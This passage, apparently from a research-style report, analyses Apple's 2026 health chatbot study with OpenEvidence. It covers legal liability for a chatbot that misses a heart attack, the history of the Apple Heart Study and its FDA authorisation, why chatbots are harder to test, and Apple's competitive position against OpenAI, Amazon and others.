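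Apple could try a different version of this defence by arguing that OpenEvidence provided the information. But Apple reportedly rewrites OpenEvidence's material in plain language, so a court could find that Apple helped create the answer.

Plaintiffs can try to avoid the issue by suing over features such as memory or a missing emergency rule instead of the text. Conway's decision in *Garcia* doesn't resolve the issue, because that dispute was over the First Amendment. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence in the Florida State University case, where the plaintiff argues that the defence doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

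### When a clinician is involved

Only Amazon can pass the man from its chatbot to a clinician. If Health AI connects him with a One Medical doctor by message, and the doctor agrees that he has strained a muscle, the man could then sue for malpractice.

The rules for suing a doctor are much more settled than those for chatbots. The patient would have to show that the doctor was treating him and that a competent doctor would have acted differently, which usually requires another doctor's testimony. A medical practice is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and doctors usually have insurance. But many states limit malpractice claims. California, for instance, caps damages for pain and suffering.

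The dispute could get complicated if Health AI's summary left out that the pain had spread to his left arm. The doctor would blame the summary, but a careful doctor would have asked about arm pain anyway. ArentFox Schiff warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk negligence claims. The man would probably sue the doctor, the practice and Amazon, and leave them to argue over how much each should pay.

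If Health AI reassured him and no clinician saw the conversation, he would face the same uncertain law as a ChatGPT user. But he could cite One Medical's Andrew Diamond, who told Fierce Healthcare that Amazon holds Health AI to "the same standards, or higher standards" than human clinicians. A jury might think it fair to judge Amazon by the standard it chose, even though Diamond's statement doesn't make the chatbot a doctor in law.

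### What changes in a research study

If the man is in Apple's study, his consent form probably can't take away his right to sue. Federal research rules prohibit consent forms that waive participants' legal rights or release a sponsor from liability for negligence. A review board that follows federal standards would enforce the ban even where the rules don't bind Apple. Apple doesn't mention waivers or compensation for injuries in its announcement.

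A company that sells a product has more freedom to limit its liability in its terms, for example by capping damages or sending disputes to arbitration. Courts don't always enforce such terms, especially after a physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a patient had signed to enter a research hospital, because hospital care is too important to the public. It is unclear whether a court would treat a free chatbot the same way.

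The consent form can still help Apple as a warning. If it said plainly that the app might fail to recognise a heart attack, the man would have trouble claiming that Apple hadn't told him. But he could still argue that Apple should have tested the guardrails better, since accepting that an app can make mistakes doesn't mean accepting carelessness by its developer.

Running a study may also give Apple duties that a company selling software wouldn't have. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about a study of lead paint in homes, Maryland's highest court held that researchers can owe participants a special duty of care, partly because of the consent agreement. If Apple learned from a survey that the man still had chest pain, he could argue that it should have contacted him.

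The small number of participants limits Apple's exposure more reliably than any legal defence. Suppose false reassurance led to one provable serious injury a year for every million users. ChatGPT, with 230 million weekly health users, would face 230 cases a year. Apple, with 200,000 participants, would have about a one in five chance of facing any that year. Apple's age limit also excludes teenagers, who are at the centre of some of the best-known suits.

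### OpenEvidence's share

The man could sue OpenEvidence as well as Apple. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiff in *Garcia*, Conway kept Google in that case because the plaintiff had adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew of the dangers. OpenEvidence's role in the Apple study is more direct than Google's was, since its AI supplies the clinical content of the answers.

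OpenEvidence's liability would depend partly on where the mistake arose. If its text listed a heart attack as a possible cause and Apple's simplified version dropped it, OpenEvidence would have a good defence. If OpenEvidence's system never mentioned the heart, Apple would try to shift the blame to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence could reply that it normally writes for doctors, who would know to consider a heart attack, and that Apple chose to show its material to the public.

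The court would need both versions of the answer to settle this. OpenEvidence reportedly deletes its copy within 24 hours, while the man may still be in intensive care. Unless Apple keeps the original text, it may be impossible to establish which company made the error.

Apple and OpenEvidence haven't published their contract, which may require one to cover the other's losses. That would determine which of them finally pays, but it wouldn't stop the man from suing both.

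### When a study creates evidence against its sponsor

A company that studies the harms of its own chatbot produces records that injured users can demand in court. OpenAI already faces this on a small scale. According to ArentFox Schiff, Winters argues that OpenAI knew of the danger before he was injured, citing its safety report for GPT-4o, in which the company acknowledged that users might become too emotionally reliant on the model.

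Apple's study could produce far more of this evidence. Suppose that by March, 40 participants had reported in surveys that the app had reassured them shortly before they needed emergency care, and that Apple left the app unchanged. If the man had his heart attack in June, he could argue that Apple had known about the problem for three months. In California, he could also seek punitive damages if he proved that Apple consciously disregarded people's safety. Without the surveys, he might have only his own conversation and an expert's opinion.

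Even if Apple fixed the app, plaintiffs might still be able to use its earlier findings against it. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But that rule often doesn't cover the investigation that revealed the problem, and California doesn't apply it to strict product liability. A certificate of confidentiality wouldn't help Apple much either, because it protects participants' identities, not the overall results.

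A company takes a legal risk if it avoids studying whether its health chatbot causes harm, although some lawyers would consider that safer. The law also holds companies responsible for dangers they should have known about, and anyone releasing a health chatbot should know that it might miss a heart attack. OpenAI and Amazon also have conversation logs and safety tests that lawyers can demand, even though neither company calls its work a study.

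The records could also help Apple. If they showed that its staff read the 40 reports within days, paused the app and added a rule about chest pain, they would be strong evidence of reasonable care. Apple would then have a better defence against a negligence claim than a company that had never looked for the problem. But this defence works only if someone at Apple reads the surveys as they arrive and has the authority to change the app before the study ends.

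## From research study to Apple product

Apple has announced no product based on its health AI study. An earlier study, the Apple Heart Study, helped Apple get FDA permission for a feature now on the Apple Watch. Some of Apple's other health research hasn't led to a product, and a chatbot would be much harder to test than the watch feature was.

### The Apple Heart Study

Apple sponsored the Heart Study and began running it with Stanford University's medical school in November 2017. The researchers tested whether an Apple Watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The condition comes and goes, so doctors often miss it.

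The watch shines green light on the wrist to detect each pulse. About every four hours, if the wearer was still, it tried to record the intervals between heartbeats for one minute. It sent an alert if five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours were irregular. The participant could then speak to a study doctor by video and receive a patch in the post. The patch recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, for up to a week.

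The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 adults in eight months, but only 450 supplied usable ECG data, according to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) and the review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*.

| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Received an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) |
| Attended the first video visit | 945 |
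| Were sent a patch | 658 |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 |
| Had atrial fibrillation while wearing it | 153 (34%) |

Participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert, and their atrial fibrillation could have stopped by then, so the last row doesn't mean that two-thirds of the alerts were false. A fairer test looks at the times when the watch detected an irregular pulse again while the participant was wearing the patch. The patch's ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation in 84% of those cases (Stanford Medicine (2019)).

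The study has serious gaps, though. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the researchers excluded 79% of the people who received alerts, including 1,216 who didn't attend the video visit and may have differed from those who did. Only people who received an alert got a patch, so the study can't show how many cases the watch missed. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the alerts prevented strokes.

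*Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that participants were 41 on average, fairly young for a study of this condition. Among those 65 and over, 3.2% received an alert, about six times the share among all participants.

Doctors in the Heart Study could act on what they found, and they urgently contacted 20 people, 18 of whom had atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 200. Apple's current study reportedly has no live medical monitoring.

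### Permission came before publication

Apple didn't wait for the Heart Study to finish before it applied to the FDA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2017 | The study begins |
| 22 June 2018 | Cut-off for enrolling the participants whose data Apple will send to the FDA |
| 9 August 2018 | The FDA receives Apple's request |
| 11 September 2018 | The FDA authorises the irregular-rhythm feature |
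| 12 September 2018 | Apple announces the feature |
| 16 March 2019 | Researchers present the study's results at a conference |
| November 2019 | *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes them |

The FDA reviewed the feature in about a month, as RAPS's *Gottlieb Defends Digital Health Approach* notes, although the law allowed it 120 days. Apple could sell the feature immediately after the decision, but doctors had to wait six months for the first presentation of the full results and 14 months for the published paper.

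The evidence Apple sent the FDA came from a small part of the study. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* reproduces the FDA's summary, which describes an analysis of 226 participants who had already received one alert. Cardiologists compared the watch's irregular one-minute readings with the ECG from the same minute. They found atrial fibrillation in 66.6% of those readings, short of the goal set before the analysis. The FDA removed the goal from the public version.

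The agency authorised the feature anyway because other results were better. Users see an alert only after several irregular readings, so the accuracy of the alert matters more to them than the accuracy of a single reading. Of the 57 participants who received an alert while wearing the patch, 78.9%, or about 45 people, received a correct one. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 89%. The 84% in the published study falls within that range, so the full results supported the FDA's early decision on this point.

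Participants in the Heart Study had agreed to this use of their data. Apple's report, which the FDA (2018) released with its order, states that they knew Apple could use the data in a regulatory submission and for commercial purposes. The consent form for the current study should show whether its participants are agreeing to the same uses.

If Apple repeated its 2018 timetable exactly, it would have an FDA decision in late August 2027, before its new study had run for a year. Apple hasn't said that it plans to apply, so this date is a calculation, not a prediction. But it shows that we can't infer the earliest date for a product from the length of the study.

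### Other studies, with and without products

Apple has since released hypertension alerts for its watch and a hearing aid feature for its AirPods Pro earphones, both with the FDA's permission (Fitt Insider, *Apple Rethinks AI Health Strategy*, 2026). When Apple announced the hypertension alerts in September 2025, it said it had trained the algorithm on data from studies with more than 100,000 participants and then tested it in a separate study of more than 2,000.

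The trial behind the hearing aid feature was smaller still, with 118 people who felt they had mild to moderate hearing loss. The FDA cited it when authorising the feature in September 2024. Participants who set up the feature themselves reported about as much benefit as those who had a professional's help.

In all three cases, the decisive test was small compared with Apple's largest studies, and researchers could check the feature against a reliable standard, such as an ECG, a blood pressure cuff or a professional fitting. Apple could do the same with a chatbot, using the current study to improve the design and then running a smaller trial for the FDA. For that trial, 500 answers that doctors had checked carefully might be more useful than two million survey responses.

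Apple has also run studies that look beyond a single feature. The Heart Study "paved the way" for three more, on women's health, hearing, and heart health and movement, according to Apple's *Empowering people to live a healthier day* (2022). In February 2025, Apple opened the still broader Apple Health Study with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The continuing study covers everything from sleep and ageing to mental health, and looks for connections such as how mental health affects heart rate (MacRumors' *Apple Announces New Health Study Involving the iPhone, Apple Watch, and AirPods* (2025)). Research like this may influence many products slightly, or none at all.

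Other projects have produced nothing that customers can use. In 2020, Apple announced research with outside partners on whether the Apple Watch could help people manage asthma and heart failure. It appears not to have released a feature for either condition. Apple has also worked for years on a sensor that would measure blood glucose without piercing the skin, but hasn't released one.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test

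The irregular-rhythm feature sends only one kind of alert, and a cardiologist can check each alert against an ECG. If the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 wears an Apple Watch and has a regular pulse, the feature should not send an alert, even though the rise may have a medical cause.

A chatbot might tell the same person that 70 is in the normal range, that a new medicine could explain the rise, that a thyroid problem is less likely, and that they can wait two weeks before calling a doctor. The first statement is easy to check. The second and third depend on facts that may not be in the conversation, and two good doctors could disagree about the fourth. A slightly reworded question could also get a different reply, as happened in the Oxford study, and that reply would need to be checked too.

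The FDA set conditions for the irregular-rhythm feature and any similar software. It hasn't set any for chatbots, but the earlier conditions show how much more chatbot makers might have to prove.

| Condition for the rhythm feature | A possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The algorithm works under expected conditions of use | Answers are safe across many kinds of question, including vague and incomplete ones |
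| The software can tell whether the pulse signal is good enough | The chatbot can tell when it needs more information |
| Users interpret the result correctly and know when to seek care | Users interpret many different answers correctly and know when to seek care |
| The label describes situations in which the feature may not work well | The label describes questions that the chatbot doesn't answer reliably |

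Apple's study could help most with the third condition. The FDA was already concerned that users might misunderstand a simple rhythm alert or rely on it too much, and then change their treatment or fail to seek it. Apple tested this with 37 people in a simulated home. All but one said the absence of an alert wouldn't affect their medical decisions. All 35 who were asked about acute symptoms said they wouldn't cut back on care.

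These answers show only what people expected to do. Apple could now collect much better evidence on a chatbot by asking many thousands of participants what they understood its advice to be and, later, what they did. That still wouldn't satisfy the first condition, because people can correctly understand advice that is wrong.

Apple could reduce the problem by asking the FDA to authorise only one function, such as identifying messages that describe a possible emergency. A panel of doctors could label several thousand messages, and Apple could count how many emergencies the software missed. This would resemble the test of the rhythm feature fairly closely. The authorisation would cover the emergency warning but not the chatbot's other answers, which Apple would still have to defend as education or get authorised separately.

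The first company to win authorisation for a health chatbot would make authorisation easier for others. The FDA's 2018 order created a new category of device, and later developers of heart-rhythm software could compare their products with Apple's. A rival could likewise compare its chatbot with the authorised one, if the two were similar enough.

### The health coach that Apple reportedly abandoned

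Apple was working on AI health advice long before it opened the current study. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was developing a health coach code-named Mulberry. Apple was training the coach on data from physicians it had hired, and specialists such as nutritionists and physical therapists were to make educational videos (9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly scales back plans for AI-powered health coach*).

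The coach, which Apple called Health+ internally, was meant to combine Apple Watch data with lab reports and questionnaires, then give users detailed reports and recommendations. Apple first planned to release it with iOS 26 in 2025. It postponed the release to the spring of 2026 and then to September, according to Bloomberg's full report in The Star, *Apple is scaling back plans for new AI-based health coach service* (2026).

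Bloomberg's *Apple Is Scaling Back Plans for AI-Based Health Coach Service* (February 2026) reported that Apple had wound the project down, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Apple declined to comment. The sources said that Apple would release some of the planned features one at a time in its Health app, including the videos and suggestions based on data already in the app. Apple was also still working on a feature that would use the iPhone's camera to assess how a person walks.

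The same people linked the decision to a change of leadership. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, had taken over its health division and didn't think the coach was good enough. He reportedly told colleagues that Apple had to move faster and that companies such as Oura and Whoop, which make health-tracking wearables, offered more useful features.

Nine months later, Apple opened a study that is expected to last a year or more, which is hard to reconcile with moving faster. Apple may be developing a product at the same time, as it did during the Heart Study, or it may have decided that health answers need more evidence than other features. Apple hasn't confirmed either explanation, but Technopolis News favours the second and presents the study as a step before Apple decides "what, if anything, to ship".

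Bloomberg's February report also described a separate chatbot that would answer questions about users' well-being. It would draw on World Knowledge Answers, an internal Apple system meant to compete with AI search services such as Perplexity. Apple hasn't said whether the study app developed from this chatbot. If it did, Apple has changed an important part, because OpenEvidence supplies the study's clinical AI.

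### What Siri can already do

Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, in June 2026. It can answer questions from the web on "virtually any topic" and find information in a user's messages and emails (Apple (2026)). In 2023, Apple said that Siri would be able to read and record some Health app data, such as steps, blood glucose and medicines taken.

An iPhone owner can probably ask Siri what a normal resting heart rate is without joining any study, but the answer would come from the web and not necessarily from medical journals. Reading out the user's heart rate is also much simpler than working out why it has risen.

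Reviewers weren't impressed by the health features Apple showed alongside the new Siri. TechRadar's *watchOS 27 may have improved the Apple Watch's AI features* (2026) found them lacking compared with Google's. One addition lets users point the camera at food and get a nutritional rating from "very low" to "very high", but the rating doesn't go into the Health app, according to the Apple blog Apfelpatient.

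### What Apple could release

Apple says that the study's findings will inform the design of health AI, but it hasn't said whether they will lead to AI answers in Siri or the Health app, as Technopolis News points out. The evidence supports some possible products better than others.

Help preparing for a doctor's appointment, which Apple has said the study will explore, would probably be the easiest feature to release. The Health app can already produce a PDF of a user's medical records, and a new feature could reduce that to a one-page note with questions for the doctor. The FDA already treats help with such questions as patient education, so Apple might not need its permission. Apple would need to show that the note leaves out nothing important and that doctors find it useful.

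More reporting supports the idea of a chatbot in the Health app. Bloomberg's sources said that Apple was moving its coaching features there, and Apple has promised a redesigned app in late 2026, in US English first (MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign*). The app already has measurements such as resting heart rate and points out trends in them. The study tests whether sharing those measurements makes answers more relevant, and the next step would be for the app to explain the trends.

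That step would make medical device rules much more likely to apply, especially if the app suggested that a user might have a disease. Apple would also need a dependable source of medical answers for far more people than the 200,000 in its study. It could extend its arrangement with OpenEvidence or build its own system. If it changed systems, the study's findings about trust and comprehension might still be useful, but its findings about the quality of answers wouldn't apply to the new system.

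Apple could also plausibly deliver the answers through Siri, which Bloomberg reported it planned to use for more advanced health questions in the longer term. Siri would first have to recognise a health question and send it to a system that uses medical sources. The study app shows citations on screen, but someone who asks about chest pain while driving can't read them. Participants in the study read the answers, so Apple would have to test spoken answers separately. Apple would also have to avoid promoting Siri for checking symptoms if it didn't want the FDA to treat Siri as a medical device.

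The case for a paid service is weaker. The evidence for it is that Apple reportedly developed the coach as a service, Cue runs the services business, and Apple already charges $9.99 a month for its Fitness+ workout videos. But Apple reportedly abandoned the coach, and nothing it has said about the study suggests that it will ask participants what they would pay. A subscription would also have to offer more than answers, which people can already get free from ChatGPT Health and Amazon Health AI. It could offer regular coaching over several months, but Apple would need evidence that the coaching improved people's sleep, fitness or health.

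Apple could also publish guidance for other developers. Its stated aims for the study include the wider industry, and tens of thousands of apps already use HealthKit. For instance, if participants understood warnings better when the warnings came first, Apple could recommend that design, or even require it of health chatbots in the App Store. It could do this without releasing a chatbot or applying to the FDA. Other developers would have good reason to ask for the full methods and results before following the advice, particularly if Apple was preparing a competing product.

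Apple could also release nothing. It reportedly spent years on the health coach and built a video studio in Oakland for it, then dropped the service before announcing it. A research study commits Apple to even less, because participants have agreed to help with research without being promised a product.

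## Apple's position among its competitors

OpenAI reaches far more people with health questions than Apple can through a study capped at 200,000 participants, but the companies' published figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

### How many people each company reaches

| Company | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 40 million a day | January 2026 | People who ask ChatGPT for health advice |
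| OpenAI | More than 230 million a week | January and June 2026 | People worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health or wellness |
| OpenAI | More than 300 million a week | July 2026 | People who ask ChatGPT health-related questions |
| Amazon | 200 million | March 2026 | Prime members |
| Amazon | "Many hundreds of thousands" | March 2026 | Interactions with Health AI, some of them simulated |
| Apple | Up to 200,000 | November 2026 | Places in the US study |

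OpenAI's figure of 230 million users comes from its own analysis of de-identified conversations. OpenAI repeated that figure on 18 June, then gave 300 million five weeks later. The number of users is unlikely to have grown by 30% in five weeks, so OpenAI was probably still quoting its January figure in June. Technopolis News describes the 300 million as queries, but OpenAI counts people, who may each ask several questions.

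None of these figures shows how many people use ChatGPT Health. The 300 million includes people in Brazil who ask ChatGPT about a cough, for example, although ChatGPT Health is available only in the United States. OpenAI hasn't said how many people have connected their medical records or Apple Health.

The figure of 200 million for Amazon, from a March headline in Fierce Healthcare, is only a potential audience. Amazon gave the same figure for its worldwide Prime membership in 2021, so it may overstate the number of Prime members in the United States, but customers don't need Prime to use Health AI. The only figure for actual use comes from One Medical's Andrew Diamond and describes the period before most customers had access. Amazon appears not to have published a user count since.

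Surveys allow a fairer comparison within the United States. Pew found that 34% of adults use chatbots for health reasons, which would be about 90 million people. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites a January survey in which 84% of people who use AI for health information used ChatGPT. Together, these results suggest that about 75 million American adults ask ChatGPT about their health, or roughly 380 for every place in Apple's study. The estimate is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

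### What Apple gives up by waiting

The longer Apple waits, the more people will get used to asking another company's chatbot about their health. EMARKETER describes health as a potentially "sticky, high-frequency" use of AI, meaning people would return often and be slow to switch.

OpenAI's figures suggest that most people who ask ChatGPT about health don't ask very often. In January, Axios reported that more than 40 million people a day did so. With 230 million people asking each week, that averages about 1.2 days a week per person. Many people also use more than one chatbot. In EMARKETER's survey, 49% used Google's Gemini for health information, so at least a third of respondents must have used both Gemini and ChatGPT. Apple could still win over people like these, although many of them already open ChatGPT for other reasons and may ask about their health at the same time.

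Connected records give people a stronger reason to stay with the assistant they already use. Suppose the person whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 70 spends a year discussing it with ChatGPT. If they switched to an Apple assistant, they could probably reconnect their hospital records in a few minutes, but their old conversations, their corrected list of medicines and the note that they had stopped running would still be stored in ChatGPT.

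OpenAI has worked to build this advantage. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, users can connect their records from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, two of the largest suppliers of medical records software. In January, OpenAI also bought Torch, a startup that combined lab results, medicines and recordings of doctor visits.

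This lead may be smaller than it looks. In an April survey by Tebra, which makes software for medical practices, 34% of people who use ChatGPT for health had never uploaded health information, while 17% had uploaded blood test results and 11% prescriptions, according to EMARKETER. The July release has since made sharing easier. Apple's Health app has been able to download hospital records since 2018, but Apple doesn't yet offer all its customers a chatbot that explains them.

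Apple also lacks the everyday use that helps a company find what to fix. OpenAI had already redesigned ChatGPT Health around its early users' habits four months before Apple opened its study. Apple's surveys may give it information about comprehension that its competitors lack, but only from people who volunteered for research.

Apple could catch up more easily on partnerships, because few of them seem to be exclusive. One Medical's patients can connect their records to ChatGPT, even though Amazon owns One Medical. Amazon plans to send Health AI users who need a specialist to hospital groups that work with One Medical, including the Cleveland Clinic and Rush in Chicago. Apple could probably make similar arrangements later, but building its own chain of clinics would take many years.

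### What Apple keeps

By most estimates, more than half of American smartphone users have an iPhone. Apple could give many of them a health assistant in a software update, without asking them to download an app or open an account. It also makes the Apple Watch, which can record the wearer's heart rate day and night and works only with an iPhone.

These advantages don't guarantee that people will use Apple's assistant. Siri has been on the iPhone since 2011, yet tens of millions of Americans take their health questions to ChatGPT. But Apple could show its assistant at the moment someone has a question. When the Health app shows that a user's resting heart rate has gone up, Apple could include a button below the chart for asking the assistant why, which OpenAI can't do in Apple's app.

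Apple also writes the rules for apps that read HealthKit data. It bans them from using the data for advertising and requires apps to get users' permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Its reviewers look more closely at medical apps that could give inaccurate information, and it can remove an app that breaks the rules.

### Supplying a competitor

Apple provides some of the data that makes ChatGPT Health useful, if the user permits it. This data can include readings from other companies' wearables, which OpenAI tells iPhone owners to share with Apple Health so that ChatGPT can read them there.

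Apple has good reasons to allow this. It makes most of its money from devices, and an Apple Watch is worth more to someone if ChatGPT can explain its readings. Apple can also earn a commission when people subscribe to ChatGPT through the App Store.

For nearly four months after the July release, the arrangement gave iPhone owners a better version of ChatGPT Health than Android owners. On 2 November, *ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something you can* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the Android app still lacked a connection to Google's health data. It had one by 24 November, according to *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026). Faisal notes that ChatGPT on Android can now use data from wearables such as Garmin, Oura and Whoop.

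OpenAI therefore depends less on Apple than it did in the summer. If Apple stopped ChatGPT from reading HealthKit data now, iPhone owners would have a worse ChatGPT than Android owners. ChatGPT could also still get health data in other ways. Hospital records reach OpenAI through b.well rather than Apple, and iPhone owners can export their data from the Health app as a file and upload it themselves.

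Apple hasn't announced any change to ChatGPT's access. If it wanted to favour its own assistant, it would have several options, with different legal risks.

| Possible change | Effect on ChatGPT Health | Probable legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Set stricter rules for all health chatbots, including Apple's | OpenAI would have to adapt its app | Low, if the rules have a real safety or privacy purpose |
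| Give Apple's assistant faster or fuller access to health data | ChatGPT would work less well by comparison | Moderate |
| Stop competing chatbots from reading HealthKit data | iPhone owners would have to type in or upload their readings | Highest |

US competition law doesn't generally require a company to help its competitors, even if it has a monopoly. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), but kept a narrow exception from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that earlier case, a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, although the ticket had been profitable. The Court upheld the verdict against the larger company. If Apple let ChatGPT read HealthKit data for years, then stopped just before releasing its own health assistant, OpenAI could argue that its case was similar. OpenAI would first have to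 prove that Apple had monopoly power, and Apple could respond that it was protecting sensitive data.

Apple also has to consider that blocking a competing health assistant would give the US Department of Justice a new example for its antitrust case against the company. The department sued Apple in March 2024 for allegedly monopolising smartphones, and accuses it of limiting what competing products, such as other companies' smartwatches, can do with an iPhone. Apple denies breaking the law, but in June 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

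Apple could more easily defend rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring every health chatbot to show emergency warnings before anything else. It could also examine OpenAI's weaker promise about training. Apple's rules don't let apps mine HealthKit data for purposes other than managing health or, with permission, health research. OpenAI could argue that training on conversations that quote such data improves its health answers, and Apple could reply that training a general-purpose model goes beyond those purposes. Apple doesn't appear to have raised the issue publicly.

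Apple would have less freedom in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires it to let other companies' products work with many of the iPhone's features. This doesn't currently help OpenAI with ChatGPT Health, which isn't available there.

### What Apple and OpenEvidence gain from each other

OpenEvidence gives Apple a quick way to offer answers based on medical journals. Many doctors use OpenEvidence, so they may take an answer from Apple's app more seriously when a patient brings one to an appointment.

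In return, OpenEvidence gets its first large consumer audience. But even a full study would have only 200,000 participants, half the number of physicians OpenEvidence says use it, and OpenEvidence can't train its models on the participants' questions. Its main gains are probably Apple's endorsement and a chance to supply a future product.

That chance could be valuable because OpenEvidence faces growing competition for doctors. On 16 November, the day after Apple opened its study, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced better clinical answers for health professionals. If OpenEvidence lost doctors to OpenAI, a contract to answer iPhone owners' questions could replace some of the lost business. But OpenEvidence would need a different way to make money from iPhone owners, since its current advertisers mainly want to reach people who prescribe medicines.

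Neither Apple nor OpenEvidence has said that their partnership is exclusive. Unless their unpublished contract prevents it, Apple could test another supplier or build its own system, and OpenEvidence could offer its answers to Samsung or Google. OpenEvidence's investors include GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI. These ties would give Apple reason to want firm guarantees before relying on OpenEvidence for hundreds of millions of answers, though they don't mean that Google or OpenAI controls the company.

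Apple is probably in a stronger position than OpenEvidence for now. If their partnership ended after the study, Apple would still have its customers and what it had learned about how they use health answers, while OpenEvidence would go back to serving professionals. Apple's position would weaken if it released a product that depended on OpenEvidence's answers.

### Other companies' assistants

Anthropic offers Claude for Healthcare to care providers and insurers. Since January, it has also let paying US subscribers connect Claude to their health records, Apple Health or Health Connect. In March, Microsoft announced Copilot Health, which combines medical records, wearable data and health history. Google has Gemini, the second most popular chatbot for health in EMARKETER's survey, and began testing a Gemini-based health coach with Fitbit users in October 2025. Google is the competitor most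 like Apple, because it also controls a phone operating system, a store for health data and a brand of wearables. Unlike Apple, it already has a chatbot that many people use for health questions.

### Prudent or late?

Apple's Sumbul Desai argues for studying health AI first. In Apple's announcement, she says that responsible innovation "starts with scientific rigor and clinical grounding". She told ABC News that this research is essential if AI is to be "a bridge, not a barrier, to better care". Harvard's John Brownstein, who doesn't work for Apple, supports the study's reasoning. He told ABC News that accurate answers aren't always useful, and that confusing or incomplete information can falsely reassure people or delay their care.

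The Oxford study gives this argument some support, because it found problems in how people use chatbots that tests of the model alone would miss. A chatbot's mistakes could also damage trust in Apple's other health products. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly reassured might stop trusting the heart alerts on their watch, even though Apple tested those separately.

Taking time to earn trust could also help Apple commercially. EMARKETER argues that general-purpose AI companies may struggle to win enough trust to handle medical records, because consumers trust healthcare providers more than technology companies. Figures from the research firm Forrester, which Fierce Healthcare reported in March, only partly support this. In Forrester's survey, 26% of consumers said they would trust an AI tool from their healthcare provider for initial guidance on symptoms or care, and 28% said they would trust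 a public one. A medical reputation may therefore attract fewer users than EMARKETER suggests. But both figures are low, so Apple still has time to persuade most people.

Nine months after Bloomberg reported that Apple had wound down its delayed health coach, the company presented a working chatbot at a major health conference, with no release date. A sceptic could say that this lets Apple look active in health AI while it works out what to sell, but no prominent analyst appears to have accused Apple outright of using the study to hide a delay. The most direct criticism of its pace reportedly came from Apple executive Eddy Cue, who told colleagues that the company had to move faster in health.

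Comments by Forrester analyst Arielle Trzcinski suggest that such a delay puts a company at a disadvantage. She told Fierce Healthcare that adoption of AI in healthcare is "a first-to-market race", and that consumers use the new tools because they are available, not because any of them is perfect. She was warning hospitals and clinics, not Apple, but the same reasoning applies to any company without a product.

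OpenAI's vice president of health products, Ashley Alexander, made a different argument against waiting at the July briefing. She said that many people can't get good or timely care, and that treating chatbots as the only factor in medical decisions could keep a useful tool from people who need it. She also said that in OpenAI's evaluations, its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time.

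If the models do as well with real users, Apple's caution is depriving some iPhone owners of helpful advice. But OpenAI has 300 million weekly health users, so even a very low error rate could affect many people. If 1 in 1,000 of those users had an emergency, a 1% failure rate would mean 3,000 missed emergencies a week. The models' results also don't show whether people would follow the advice, which Apple wants to study.

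There is strong evidence that Apple is late, but only weak evidence that it is using the study to hide this. Cue reportedly thought the coach wasn't good enough, which would be a sensible reason to drop it and do more research. Dropping it would also leave Apple with nothing to release in 2026, so Apple may have had both motives for the study. Apple hasn't said when it began planning the study. If it began before the coach failed, the study would look less like a replacement for a missing product.
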